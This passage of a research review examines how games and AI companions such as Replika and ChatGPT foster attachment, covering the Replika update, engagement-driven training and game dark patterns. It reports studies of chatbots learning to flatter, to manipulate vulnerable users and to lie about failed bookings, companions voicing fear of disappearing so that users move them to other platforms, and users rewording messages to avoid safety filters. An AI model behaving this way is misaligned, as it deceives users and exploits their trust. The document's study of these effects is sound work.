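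Chen and colleagues note that a company could make the system maximise spending instead of retention. Activision, the publisher of the Call of Duty shooting games, has patented a method for encouraging purchases, described in *System and method for driving microtransactions in multiplayer video games* (Marr, Kaplan and Lewis, 2017). The patented system uses a player's profile, or what would be useful in a particular level, to identify an item she might want but doesn't own. It then puts her in a match with another player who has the item and records whether she buys it. For example, someone who wants to become an expert sniper might meet a highly skilled one and be tempted to buy the same rifle. After the purchase, the system can place her in a match where the rifle is especially effective, to give her the impression that she spent her money well.

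This is an attempt to persuade without a message. The player sees a good sniper with a good rifle, both of them real, and draws her own conclusion. She doesn't know that the company matched them to sell her the rifle, or that it chose her next match to make the rifle look good after she bought it. Choosing that next match is manipulation because it gives her misleading evidence about what she bought.

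There is no good evidence that any company has used the method. When the patent became public in October 2017, an Activision spokesperson called it exploratory work by a research team separate from the game studios and said, "It has not been implemented in-game" (Gwaltney, 2017, *Activision Patent Encourages Microtransaction Spending Through Matchmaking*). Bungie, whose game Destiny Activision published at the time, also denied using it, according to GameSpot's *Activision Clarifies Its Patent For Encouraging Microtransactions*. Companies often patent ideas they never use. But these are the companies' own statements, and players would find them very hard to check, because a sniper chosen by the system for commercial reasons looks like any other sniper.

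More is known about ordinary matchmaking. Activision's *The Role of Skill in Matchmaking* (2024) describes internet connection quality as the most important factor in Call of Duty matchmaking and skill as one of several others. It also revealed an experiment on players. PC Gamer reported that Activision had secretly loosened skill matching for half of them and concluded that players prefer closer matching even if they don't realise it. The experiment concerned the quality of matches, not sales, and its result may well have improved the game. It also shows that a publisher can change the opponents of a very large number of people and measure their responses without their knowledge.

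### What people say and what they do

Chats show what people say about themselves, such as a quarrel with a brother, a diagnosis or a candidate they can't stand, but people may be wrong, lie or leave things out. Gameplay records show how people act when they win, when they lose and when their friends are watching. This behavior is harder to fake for months, but the records don't include the reasons for it. A log can show that a player quit an archery game after three losses, but not whether she was angry, tired or late for work.

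Play also takes place under artificial rules, so people may behave differently outside the game. Someone who gambles away virtual gold may be careful with a pension, and someone who betrays allies to win a strategy game may be a loyal friend. Gameplay records should therefore be most reliable for predicting further behaviour in the same game, including purchases, and less reliable the less that behaviour resembles what was recorded. The evidence so far fits this. Electronic Arts could estimate from simple match records how likely players were to stop playing, while predictions of politics from movement were barely better than chance.

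So gameplay records are probably more useful than conversations for keeping players and selling to them. But a few frank conversations would probably reveal more than a thousand matches about how to change someone's views on immigration. Many games already have both kinds of data, since their logs can include players' text and voice chat, and a game with AI characters could also ask questions. The archery player might tell a friendly AI blacksmith that she doesn't mind losing, and the game could compare her answer with the 15 seconds she took to quit.

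## Attachment to an AI companion: Replika and its users

The argument's second premise is that users become attached to the characters they talk to. Psychologists use "attachment" for a bond in which someone seeks closeness to a figure, turns to it in distress and suffers when separated from it. They developed the idea to explain how infants relate to their caregivers, and later applied it to adults' relationships and to bonds with pets and objects. Researchers disagree about whether it also describes users' bonds with an app.

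### Four markers of attachment

De Freitas argues that people do become attached to AI companions, because users show all four markers of an attachment relationship. For example, a user who dreads phoning her brother and is attached to her companion will want to be in touch with it through the day, even when she has nothing particular to tell it (proximity maintenance). A weekend without it will make her miserable, not just bored (separation distress). After a bad call with her brother, she will go to it for comfort (safe haven). Knowing that it will be there afterwards will also make her more willing to call him (secure base).

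People become attached to one particular figure, and a substitute with the same features doesn't easily take its place. Heavy use alone doesn't show attachment. Someone who does a crossword on an app every morning has a habit, and if the app closes, another crossword app will do. Liking a chatbot isn't enough either, since people can find it funny and look forward to using it, yet never think of it when something goes wrong.

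Attachment to an AI companion also differs from a fan's bond with a television presenter who doesn't know the fan exists. *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025) traces the term "parasocial", used for such one-sided bonds, to early work on television and radio audiences, and notes that AI systems differ from broadcasters because they can talk back. A scripted game character falls somewhere in between. It answers the player, but only with lines written for all players, so it can't respond to events in a particular player's life, such as a divorce.

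Psychologists also describe a caregiving system, the motives that lead people to protect and comfort someone who seems distressed. A companion can trigger it by claiming to be lonely or afraid. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites an analysis of forum posts by Replika users, which found signs of emotional dependence and suggested that the app's expressions of intense need may encourage that dependence. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) lists a tendency to make users feel protective as a trait that could harm them.

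De Freitas uses caregiving to explain why guilt appeals at goodbye keep people talking. In this account, a user who leaves gives up a source of comfort and abandons someone who seems to need her. De Freitas predicts that such appeals will work better on more attached users, but cites no test of this. The appeals don't seem to require attachment, since the people who stayed longer with Jessie had known her for only fifteen minutes.

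### Replika and the update of February 2023

Eugenia Kuyda, whose company Luka released Replika in November 2017, has said that the app grew out of a chatbot she made from the text messages of a friend who died in 2015. Users can talk to a Replika as a friend for free but have to pay to make it a partner, spouse, sibling or mentor. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) reports that a subscription cost $19.99 a month or $299.99 for life, and that roughly half of users were in a romantic relationship with their companion.

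Replika's paid subscription included erotic role-play. On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that children could reach sexual content. The company had 20 days to comply or risk a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue. It tightened its age checks and removed erotic role-play worldwide without telling users first. Companions that had flirted with users the day before now replied to their advances with "let's change the subject".

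Users wrote on Reddit and Discord about heartbreak and sexual rejection, and Reddit moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On 24 March, Luka let people who had joined before February return to the old version. Italy fined the company €5 million in 2025.

Other companions have disappeared altogether. When the app Soulmate closed in 2023, a user whom Scientific American calls Mike lost Anne, the chatbot he had created with it. "I hope she can come back," he told a researcher. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) reports that no platform has deliberately designed a way for these relationships to end.

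### Measuring the loss

De Freitas, Castelo and their colleagues used the Replika update as a natural experiment. They published the final version of their paper, *Mourning the loss of AI companions*, in Nature Human Behaviour in 2026. It adds a comparison with OpenAI's release of GPT-5 in August 2025, when many ChatGPT users found the new model colder than its predecessor, GPT-4o.

*Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) classified 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after updates to Replika and ChatGPT. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% in the Replika communities and from 20% to 33% in the ChatGPT ones. In both, people wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else".

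The larger rise among Replika users fits the idea that people form closer bonds with companions than with assistants. But the updates also differed in that Replika removed a paid feature without notice, whereas OpenAI had advertised its new model in advance. Some Replika users were also angry as customers. In the 2024 version of the study, which covered only Replika, posts containing the word "refund" rose from 3 to 321.

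In that version, De Freitas and colleagues also checked for a similar rise in negative posts at the same time in 2022 and after a different Replika update in June 2023, and found none. Two of the researchers read 100 posts that software had labelled as sad. Of these, 65 openly expressed sadness, and 40 linked it to the total loss of the user's Replika. However, posts per day roughly quadrupled after the update, from 93 to 374, so part of the change in tone may come from upset people who had rarely posted before.

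Among posts about losing an attachment, about 20% of those by Replika users and 15% of those by ChatGPT users also mentioned mental health, with words such as "depressed" or "can't cope". These posts were a small part of the whole discussion. In the 2024 analysis, posts mentioning mental health rose from 4 to 63 (from 0.13% to 0.65% of all Replika posts). Using such words doesn't show that someone has a mental illness, and people who post about a chatbot on Reddit are probably among its keenest users.

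In one survey, the researchers asked 101 members of Reddit's Replika communities how close they felt to their companion and to various people, apps and brands, how much support they got from each, and how satisfied they were with each. They rated Replika above a close friend on all three measures, and below only a close family member. But they felt about as close to their colleagues and acquaintances as to apps and brands, so they may have been more isolated than most people.

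In a second survey, 120 Replika users imagined that their companion and six other things they were fond of no longer existed. They rated how much they would mourn each one on a 100-point scale. The average was 64.0 for Replika, 74.8 for a pet and 46.6 for a favourite brand. They also expected to mourn Replika more than a favourite game character, car, app or voice assistant. Yet they expected to be about as disappointed by losing the game character, car or app as by losing Replika, which suggests that they distinguished mourning from disappointment.

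Habit explains some of the mourning. How often people used something accounted for 17% of the variation in their answers about mourning, compared with 6% for the type of thing it was, although people also spend more time with things they are attached to. Another weakness of the comparison with game characters is that some respondents may have had only a casual interest in games, since the researchers recruited through Replika's official Reddit and Discord communities, with the chief executive's help. A player who had spent 300 hours with one character might answer differently, especially if that character could hold a conversation.

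Two experiments tested whether a change to the companion causes the mourning. In the first, 320 people who used companion apps imagined an update. Average mourning was 8.5 if nothing changed, 50.6 if the companion became cold and rejected them, and 39.0 if that happened but the company let them go back to the old version.

The second experiment, with 302 users, tested reactions to improvements. Some participants imagined that their companion could now talk to more than 8,000 other people at once and was deeply in love with over 600 of them. Their mourning averaged 40.0, compared with 21.4 for a companion that had only become better at understanding language and 13.9 for one that hadn't changed. Users may grieve over a change that engineers consider an upgrade. Participants in both experiments were randomly assigned, so the cause is clear, but they only imagined the loss and may be poor judges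 of how they would feel after a real one.

### Comfort and loneliness

De Freitas told Boles that attachment to an AI "is not problematic per se" and can give people a sense of security. The best evidence of a benefit comes from experiments on loneliness that De Freitas ran with other colleagues. For the experiments, the team used GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, to build a chatbot that gave caring replies. It was also called Jessie, paused as if typing and remembered the last 40 messages, according to Sasin's *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, an account of a research seminar.

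Talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness more than watching YouTube, writing in a journal or using a task-focused assistant, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. The researchers attribute this mainly to people feeling heard. Over a week of daily use, people felt less lonely after each conversation, but the relief was temporary and didn't build up.

A human may do better than a chatbot over a longer period. Li, Folk and colleagues, whose work De Freitas cites, found that daily texting with a randomly assigned human peer reduced loneliness more than daily texting with a chatbot. The comparison somewhat favored the human pairs, because they had met briefly in person beforehand and it is unclear whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. But a stranger can help without being especially supportive, for example by introducing someone to his friends or suggesting lunch.

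In a survey of students who used Replika, 3% reported that it had helped prevent them from killing themselves. Ninety per cent of those surveyed were lonely, and 90% felt moderate to high social support from the app (Dolan, 2026, *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*). If even some of the 3% were right, the app helped save lives. But a survey without a comparison group can't show what would have happened otherwise, and it misses anyone who had already stopped using the app because it made them feel worse.

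The longer-term effects are less certain. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* (2026) describes work that combined social media data with users' first-hand accounts. It quotes one of the university's researchers warning, "we don't yet know what these systems are doing to us".

### Are companions unusually strong attachment targets?

De Freitas also claims that companions are "hyper attachment objects", which provoke especially strong attachment because they combine features that other targets of attachment have only in part. Pets can't validate a person's feelings about a relative, for example, and friends aren't always available. A companion responds to the user, seems to empathise, is always available, appears to have an inner life, validates feelings, doesn't judge and can appear to need care.

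The surveys support a weaker version of this claim. Replika users expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology but less than a pet, even though De Freitas lists pets as lacking empathy and validation. They also felt closer to a family member than to their companion. Adding up these features is therefore not enough to predict the strength of a bond. Something else must also matter, perhaps a shared history or a body to touch.

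ChatGPT is also always available, answers what people say and often validates them, yet in a similar survey its users ranked it below every human relationship. Replika's design may explain the difference, or Replika may attract people who are already looking for a close bond. De Freitas suspects both. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to assign people to companions at random, as Kirk and colleagues did in a trial that varied how strongly a model sought a relationship.

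The strength of the evidence also varies across the four markers. Interviews with 14 Replika users showed people talking to the app daily and keeping it open while they worked, which could be proximity maintenance or just a habit. The evidence for separation distress, which comes from reactions to the updates, is stronger. The loneliness experiments are consistent with a safe haven, but being comforted by a chatbot once doesn't show that someone will turn to one in a crisis.

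The secure base has the least support, and De Freitas calls this evidence the "most tentative". In a six-week study, students who used a wellness companion felt more connected to their university than students who had no app. In the survey of American teenagers cited earlier, 18% used companions to practise social interactions. Neither result shows that people explored the world more confidently because they knew they could return to the companion. The students might have benefited from any kind of encouragement, and people can practise conversation without being attached to what they practise with. Other studies have raised concerns that companions weaken social skills or replace time with people, but the strongest of these lacked a comparison group without AI.

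A review led by the psychologists Onour Impram and Attila Szabo is more sceptical. Dolan reports that it examined 12 studies of robots and chatbots and concluded that the studies don't show true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. The reviewers argue that researchers in this field often use clinical terms for what may be ordinary companionship or reliance. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, another review, similarly finds that the evidence doesn't establish emotional dependency on companions as a clinical disorder. Impram and Szabo's selection of studies was not exhaustive, and it stopped at 2025, before the final version of the mourning study appeared. But their criticism does apply to De Freitas's case, which takes the four markers from separate studies of different people and so can't show how many users have all four.

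This dispute may matter less for persuasion than for psychology. A persuader would benefit if a user turned to the companion when upset and feared losing it, whether or not the bond met the full definition. A secure base might even make persuasion harder, because someone who feels secure is freer to ask other people what they think.

### How users keep a companion the same

People who care about a particular companion have a reason to protect it from the company that runs it. *Large Language Lovers* (Lee, Bo and colleagues, 2026) examines how users of general-purpose chatbots, mainly ChatGPT, do this. The study analysed 41,867 posts and comments from r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit community with over 75,000 members, along with a survey of 43 people and interviews with 13. None of the interviewees had set out to find a romantic partner, and some had started by asking for help with job applications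 or creative writing.

About a third of the Reddit discussion was about model changes or ways of coping with them. Several people felt that GPT-5 had silenced or censored their companion. An earlier study of the same community, *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), quotes a user who was grieving because "they are nothing like themselves on GPT-5". But some people liked the new model and found it clearer and less prone to flattery. Others joined a public campaign to bring GPT-4o back, the subject of *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026).

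Lee and colleagues call the users' methods "steering strategies". Many users write custom instructions, which describe how the model should behave in every chat, although some prefer to let a personality emerge and feel uneasy about controlling it. To maintain the companion, users keep documents of shared memories and milestones, often outside the platform, and trim them when they grow too long. These documents are much like the memory summary that software writes for a chatbot, except that the user can read and edit them.

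After an update, users try to bring the old personality back. They repeat phrases or private jokes that used to set the tone, and some reword their messages to avoid triggering safety filters. If this fails, they may copy the memories and instructions to a rival such as Claude, Grok or Gemini, or to a model on their own computer. One interviewee found her companion much the same on Grok, "maybe a little less poetic". Others doubted that their companion was still the same one after the move.

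Hwang and colleagues' research suggests that people can come to see a new chatbot much as they see the companion they already have. They had 110 companion users talk to a generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. By the third week, participants' perceptions of it were converging with those of their own companions. Part of what makes a companion seem special may therefore come from the user, though similar perceptions don't mean that the bond is equally strong.

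Many of Lee and colleagues' interviewees said that their companions had encouraged the move. Some companions' messages had expressed panic or a fear of disappearing, which the researchers think probably pushed people to act. These messages appealed to the caregiving system, but they helped ChatGPT's competitors. A model can evidently produce such appeals even when they don't increase its operator's revenue.

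One interviewee also credited a companion with influencing their decision to leave a religion. That decision affects life outside the app much more than another half minute of chat or a monthly subscription does. Nothing in the account indicates that the companion was trying to get the person to leave, and one recollection isn't enough to tell whether they would have left anyway.

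## How training and design make a model seek attachment

A chatbot can become clingy or flattering without anyone asking for it, because developers train chatbots partly on people's reactions, and people often react well to relationship-seeking behaviour. A model shows this behaviour when it says things to build a bond, such as expressing warmth, claiming to have feelings, telling stories about itself or seeming invested in the user.

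### How a thumbs-up changes a chatbot

Suppose the woman who dreads phoning her brother tells a chatbot that she has put off the call again. One possible reply suggests ringing on Sunday and keeping off the subject of the house. Another begins, "I'm so glad you told me. You can always come to me." She gives the second one a thumbs-up. Training on feedback like hers usually goes like this:

1. The company collects a large number of replies and users' reactions to them, such as a thumbs-up, a heart or a decision to keep talking.
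2. It trains a second model, the reward model, to predict how users will react to a given reply.
3. The chatbot writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and software adjusts the chatbot so that it writes more of the kind that scored well.
4. The company releases the new version, collects reactions to it and starts again.

If warm replies get slightly more approval than practical ones, each round of training can make the chatbot slightly warmer, even if nobody at the company wants users to become attached. The process also misses most of what happens later. If a practical reply leads to a good phone call a few days later, for example, the user probably won't go back to rate it.

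### Training on engagement at Chai

The companion platform Chai was an early and unusually open example. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) tried to make its users talk for longer and come back more often. Paying people to judge which replies are engaging is slow and expensive, so the researchers relied on users' behavior instead. One version counted a reply as engaging if the user sent at least two more messages, and another if the user didn't press the button for a different reply.

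They trained small reward models on millions of these examples. Without retraining the chatbot, they had it write four replies to each message and showed the user only the highest-scoring one. In one test, this made conversations 51% longer on average.

A 30-day test with new users compared three reward models. The table shows the change relative to the same chatbot without one.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users still active on day 30 |
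|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Selecting replies that kept people talking lengthened conversations the most but did the least to bring people back, so a company has to decide which kind of engagement it wants. Irvine and colleagues showed that a company can greatly increase engagement without working out what makes a reply engaging. They measured how long people talked and whether they returned, but not what the selected replies were like, so their results don't show whether Chai's chatbots became clingier.

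### When only a few users reward bad behaviour

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used language models to simulate chatbot users throughout training. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they badly wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and gave a thumbs-up if it encouraged them. The chatbot, a small version of Meta's Llama 3, gave almost no harmful replies at first, but within a few rounds of training it was encouraging users and sometimes offering practical tips.

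The researchers then made only 2% of the users respond in this way. These users' background details suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The chatbot learned to encourage them while still giving everyone else proper advice. A real companion's memory of its user could contain similar hints.

A model that learns harmful behaviour from user feedback is hard to detect. When only 2% of users rewarded bad advice, the trained model scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Adding examples of safe behaviour to the training data did little to stop harmful therapy advice, even when they made up as much as three-quarters of the data. Filtering out harmful conversations worked better, but a booking assistant that had learned to lie about failed bookings learned to talk users out of the trip instead.

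No real people took part, and Williams and colleagues deliberately chose situations where bad advice would earn good ratings. The experiment shows what training can do if some users reward harmful replies, but it doesn't measure how many real users would reward them.

### Hearts at Meta and thumbs at OpenAI

Meta has since tried a similar method on the real users of its assistant, Meta AI. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which replies users would react to with a heart. Users gave hearts to about one message in a thousand. The researchers then trained versions of the chatbot for hearts, helpfulness and safety, varying the weight given to hearts.

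The version with the heaviest weight on hearts received 28% more of them, but its helpfulness score fell by 16%. Its tone became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks. The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship, where people were already using the assistant as company.

However, this chatbot didn't become clingy. People often put a heart on the last message of a conversation, and in the training data a reply containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average reply to get one. After training, the chatbot said "bye" about four times as often, asked roughly half as many follow-up questions and sometimes said goodbye to people who had only just greeted it. A reward for longer conversations, like Chai's, would presumably have discouraged those goodbyes. Both kinds of feedback can favour warmth, but rewarding time spent seems likelier than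 rewarding approval to make a chatbot clingy.

OpenAI had a more public failure with GPT-4o, the model that many ChatGPT users later mourned. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update on 25 April 2025 made the model flatter people, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* reports that OpenAI had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, which weakened the influence of the main reward signal.

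The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which summarises an investigation by The New York Times, reports that the team responsible for the model's tone had warned before the release that this version was too sycophantic. But users who tried it came back more often, and OpenAI released it. The warning had made the flattery foreseeable. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) argues that companies should be held accountable for whether they recognise such effects as foreseeable and limit them, rather than for what they intended.

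Chat logs suggest which behaviours a reward for long conversations might favour. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people whose chatbot use had reportedly harmed them psychologically. When either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. When the chatbot implied that it was sentient, the rest was more than 50% longer. These messages may not have caused the extra length, since people who are already absorbed in a conversation may be more likely to turn it romantic. A sample of 19 people, all reportedly harmed, also can't represent users in general.

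### A trial that varied how strongly a model sought a relationship

To find out what relationship-seeking does to users, Kirk and colleagues made one model warmer or colder and randomly assigned people to the different versions. They used a steering vector, a way of changing a model's behaviour while it runs. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers, its internal state *h*. The researchers collected thousands of pairs of replies, one relationship-seeking and one aloof. From these they trained another list of numbers, *v*. Adding *v* to the state makes the first kind of reply more likely, and subtracting it makes the second kind more likely. During a conversation, the software replaces *h* with

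*h* + λ*v*

where λ works like a dial. At +1 the model sought a relationship most strongly, at −1 it was cold and formal, and at 0 it behaved as usual.

Written instructions could also make a model warmer, but users can override them. When simulated users asked for a different manner halfway through a conversation, models following written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale. The steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point, although that test used stronger settings (±1.5) than the trial did.

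In the main trial, the 2,028 British adults from the researchers' survey on AI companionship talked to Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available Meta model, for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five settings of λ, to emotional topics or debates about British policy, and to a version with or without memory of earlier chats. In a separate study, 1,506 people had one session and answered more questions about a month later.

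The table compares people who had the two warm settings (+0.5 and +1) with people who had the two cold ones (−0.5 and −1), on scales from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Warm minus cold |
|---|---|
| Found the model engaging | +7.40 |
| Liked the model | +5.44 |
| Found the model helpful | +0.22 (not significant) |
| Separation distress | +6.04 |
| Felt connected and understood | +10.34 |
| Relied on the model | +2.71 |
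| Felt comfortable sharing personal thoughts | +2.47 |
| Saw the model as a friend, not a tool | +14.48 |
| Expected to seek AI companionship in future | +5.83 |
| Felt that AI seems conscious | +11.01 |
| Believed that AI really is conscious | +4.93 |

Separation distress here means agreeing with a single statement about feeling sad that the week's conversations were over, which is milder than the grief of Replika's users. The friend rating changed the most, but on average participants still saw the model as more of a tool than a friend.

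Memory made little difference to most outcomes, as in Google DeepMind's five-day trial. Warmth may partly substitute for memory. Among people whose model had no memory, those with a warm version were more likely to think it remembered them.

### Liking less and wanting more

In the first session, people rated the warm models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people had tired of the warm models and come to like the cold ones more. People also felt less understood as time went on. Yet their separation distress rose over the month, and it rose faster with the warm models.

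Kirk and colleagues interpret this with a distinction from addiction research between liking something and wanting it. They sorted participants by whether their liking and wanting had risen or fallen over the month, and found that 23% had come to want the model more while liking it less. This group was about 4 percentage points larger with a warm model than with a cold one, or one extra person for every 23. It was about 9 points larger with a warm model and emotional topics than with a cold model and political topics, or one extra person for every 11.

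People can show this pattern without being dependent on the model. The sorting used only the direction of each change, so it would include someone who liked the model a little less and felt a little sadder. Most of the rise in sadness also came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the model, so it may reflect ordinary sadness about an ending rather than dependence.

At the end, participants could say goodbye to the model before the researchers shut it down. Saying goodbye took extra time for no extra pay, and about 44% did it. The rate was highest at moderate warmth, but participants weren't significantly more likely to say goodbye to the warm models as a group than to the cold ones.

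The warm models lifted people's mood by about 2.5 points just after a conversation, but this benefit shrank over the month. They had no detectable effect on emotional health (mainly depression, anxiety and general wellbeing) or social health (mainly loneliness and social ties). People assigned to emotional topics ended with very slightly worse emotional health than those assigned to policy debates, by 0.06 standard deviations.

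### A change of opinion that nobody argued for

The trial's conversations were about personal wellbeing or British policy, not whether machines have minds. But after a month, people who talked to warm models were more inclined to believe that AI can really feel emotions, pleasure and pain. The difference was 4.93 points, though most participants still thought that AI wasn't conscious. In the study with only one session, the difference a month later was 0.88 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

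Of all the results, this one comes closest to a change in people's views outside the app, and it was a by-product of making the model friendlier. But the warm versions claimed to have feelings and experiences, and participants who believed those claims could reasonably have treated them as evidence. People also learn about AI by talking to one, so the result doesn't show that warmth alone would change their views on a subject like immigration. The trial included persuasion tasks on moral dilemmas and charitable giving, which the researchers left for a separate paper.

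### How far the results apply

The comparison is between warm models and deliberately cold ones, so it probably exaggerates the effect of making an ordinary chatbot somewhat warmer. Llama 3.1 70B is also much smaller than the leading commercial models, which may hold people's interest longer.

Participants earned £12 an hour plus bonuses for finishing each week, which gave bored participants a reason to stay that users of a real app don't have. The trial therefore can't show how many people would have come back unpaid. It also provides little evidence about the lonely or distressed people who might seek out a companion and respond more strongly.

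The researchers randomly assigned people to versions of the model, but not to the month-long trial or the single-session study, so comparisons between the two studies are weaker. People were about twice as likely to say goodbye after a month as after one session, for instance, but the two groups may have differed in other ways.

### Is moderate warmth a limit or a target?

Engagement, attachment, the friend rating and interest in future companionship didn't keep rising with warmth. They all peaked near λ = 0.5 and were lower at 1, perhaps because people found the most effusive version false or unsettling. With only five settings tested, the true peak could be at a somewhat higher or lower λ. Belief that AI is really conscious, however, rose steadily with λ.

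Kirk and colleagues also gave 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 the same 100 prompts and had GPT-4.1 score the replies for relationship-seeking from 1 to 10. Scores rose by an average of 0.95 points a year. The median model from 2025 matched a λ of about 0.28, so it was more relationship-seeking than the unsteered Llama but below the peak. Single replies are weak evidence of how a model behaves after months of conversation, and the analysis doesn't cover models released in 2026.

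More warmth may also mean more flattery. As λ rose from −1.5 to 1.5, the steered model's score on sycophancy tests increased from 36.9% to 88.6%. *The geometry of yes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a similar link between flattery and a model's internal representations of "loving" and "happy". Suppressing these representations reduces the flattery but makes the model harsher, so developers may find it hard to remove flattery without also removing warmth.

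A chatbot that gushes too much will annoy users, which probably rules out extreme warmth. But the moderate warmth that people found most engaging was also the level at which they became most attached. A company that compared versions in the usual way and kept the one users preferred could end up at that level without ever measuring attachment, helped by users' dislike of too much warmth. That level is also an average, and a chatbot that adapts to each user could be warmer with the people who respond to warmth most.

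Collecting feedback over a longer period would help only if companies measured the right thing. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction after the GPT‑4o update. In the trial, the warm models lost well over half of their advantage in engagingness over a month of use, so later ratings would reward warmth less. But many companies judge long-term success by whether people return, and people may return to something they increasingly want even as they enjoy it less. Training on return visits could therefore strengthen attachment.

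*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the companion app Flourish didn't use the manipulative farewells found in other apps, and concludes that such tactics are a design choice. A company that made its chatbot more reserved might lose fewer users than early tests suggest, since people in the trial came to like the cold models more over the month.

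## Dark patterns in games and in companion conversations

Game companies had methods for keeping people playing and spending long before chatbots could generate messages urging users to stay, and researchers have studied those methods for more than a decade. The designer Harry Brignull introduced the term "dark pattern" in 2010 for interfaces that trick people, such as one that makes a subscription easy to buy but hard to cancel. Games need a separate definition because players often want to be tricked, frustrated or frightened.

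### When is a game design dark?

Zagal, Björk and Lewis (2013), in *Dark Patterns in the Design of Games*, define a dark pattern as a design that a game's creator uses on purpose to give players a bad experience without their consent and against their best interests. The consent condition excludes Painstation, which punishes players with electric shocks and burns, because people who play it know what to expect. The best-interests condition excludes the horror game Eternal Darkness, which displays fake messages reporting that the player's saved game is gone. Players don't agree to this in advance, but it gives them the kind of scare they bought the game for.

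In *Against "Dark Game Design Patterns"*, Deterding, Stenros and Montola (2020) object that this definition depends on what designers intend and what players want, yet the paper that proposed it treats features such as repetitive tasks as dark in themselves. They also find no evidence in that paper of what players think, and suspect it is biased against the free social games that were becoming popular at the time. They do think its questions about regret and transparency are a useful place to start.

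Intent is especially hard to establish. According to King, Fitton and Cassidy's *Investigating Players' Perceptions of Deceptive Design Practices within a 3D Gameplay Context* (2023), many publishers of free games test small changes on players and keep whichever earns the most. A harmful design can survive that process even if nobody intended harm. It therefore makes sense to leave intent out of the definition, as Rauh and colleagues do, but keep the questions about consent and the player's interests.

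Zagal and colleagues sort dark patterns by whether the player loses time, money or standing with friends. A later taxonomy by Gray and colleagues, which *Playful but Persuasive* (2025) summarises, sorts them by method. It merges ten earlier schemes into 64 types under five strategies: sneaking, obstruction, interface interference, forced action and social engineering. Making prices hard to compare, for example, is a form of obstruction. Gray's taxonomy works for any website or app, but Zagal's describes games better, because the trick in a game is often in the rules rather than the menus.

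### Five common forms

Grinding means repeating dull tasks to make progress. New players can't easily tell how long it will take, and competitive players don't want to fall behind people who have played more. *From Motivating to Manipulative* (Hadan, Sgandurra and colleagues, 2024) studies the shooting game Overwatch after its publisher replaced a one-off purchase with a free sequel that sells extras. Players who bought the premium "battle pass", a series of rewards that resets every season, could unlock a new character at level 1. Everyone else had to reach level 55. In the next season, a level took 10,000 points and a weekly challenge earned 5,000, so 55 levels would take 110 challenges, though players can also earn points in other ways. Players on Reddit described frustration and disappointment, and some quit. But people who post complaints aren't typical players, and others find grinding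 worthwhile when it offers variety and a sense of achievement.

Appointment play makes people return at times the game sets. In FarmVille, a farming game on Facebook, crops ripened after a fixed number of hours and then withered if nobody harvested them. People dislike losing something they already have, so a player might plan her evening around the harvest. Zagal and colleagues don't object to a Pokémon that appears only at night, because players can finish the game without it. Hadan and colleagues cite research in which daily tasks made some players feel accomplished and others feel obliged to play. The evidence of harm is mostly players' own accounts.

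In-game currencies make it harder to keep track of real prices. Suppose a shop sells coins only in $10 packs of 1,000, and a costume costs 1,100 coins. The player has to buy two packs, and the 900 leftover coins are wasted unless she buys something else. Hadan and colleagues found this kind of mismatch between prices and coin packs in Overwatch 2. The likely harm is overspending by a minority of players. King and colleagues report that Candy Crush Saga earned $1.19 billion in 2020, although its developer has said that 70% of the players who complete the game have never paid anything.

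A loot box is a package of random virtual items that a player buys without knowing what is inside. If the contents disappoint her, she may be tempted to buy another in case it holds the item she wants. In *Level Up or Game Over*, Niknejad, Mildner and colleagues (2024) cite research that associates loot boxes with problem gambling. This is the most serious harm that researchers have linked to any of the five forms, but the association doesn't show whether loot boxes cause gambling problems or attract people who already have them. In either case, the company would be profiting from people who find it hard to stop. Zagal and colleagues excluded gambling from their list because gamblers have presumably made an informed decision, but that reasoning doesn't hold if the company misleads players about the odds.

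The fifth form, social obligation, uses people's sense of duty to their friends. Zagal and colleagues quote a FarmVille player who wrote that it was almost impossible to advance without paying or having at least eight "neighbours" in the game. The player's mother had joined because a friend asked her to, and she then recruited her husband, two of her sisters, the player and the player's fiancée. Some games even misrepresent what friends have done. SimCity Social notified one of the researchers that a friend named Betty had sent a gift, but she had not.

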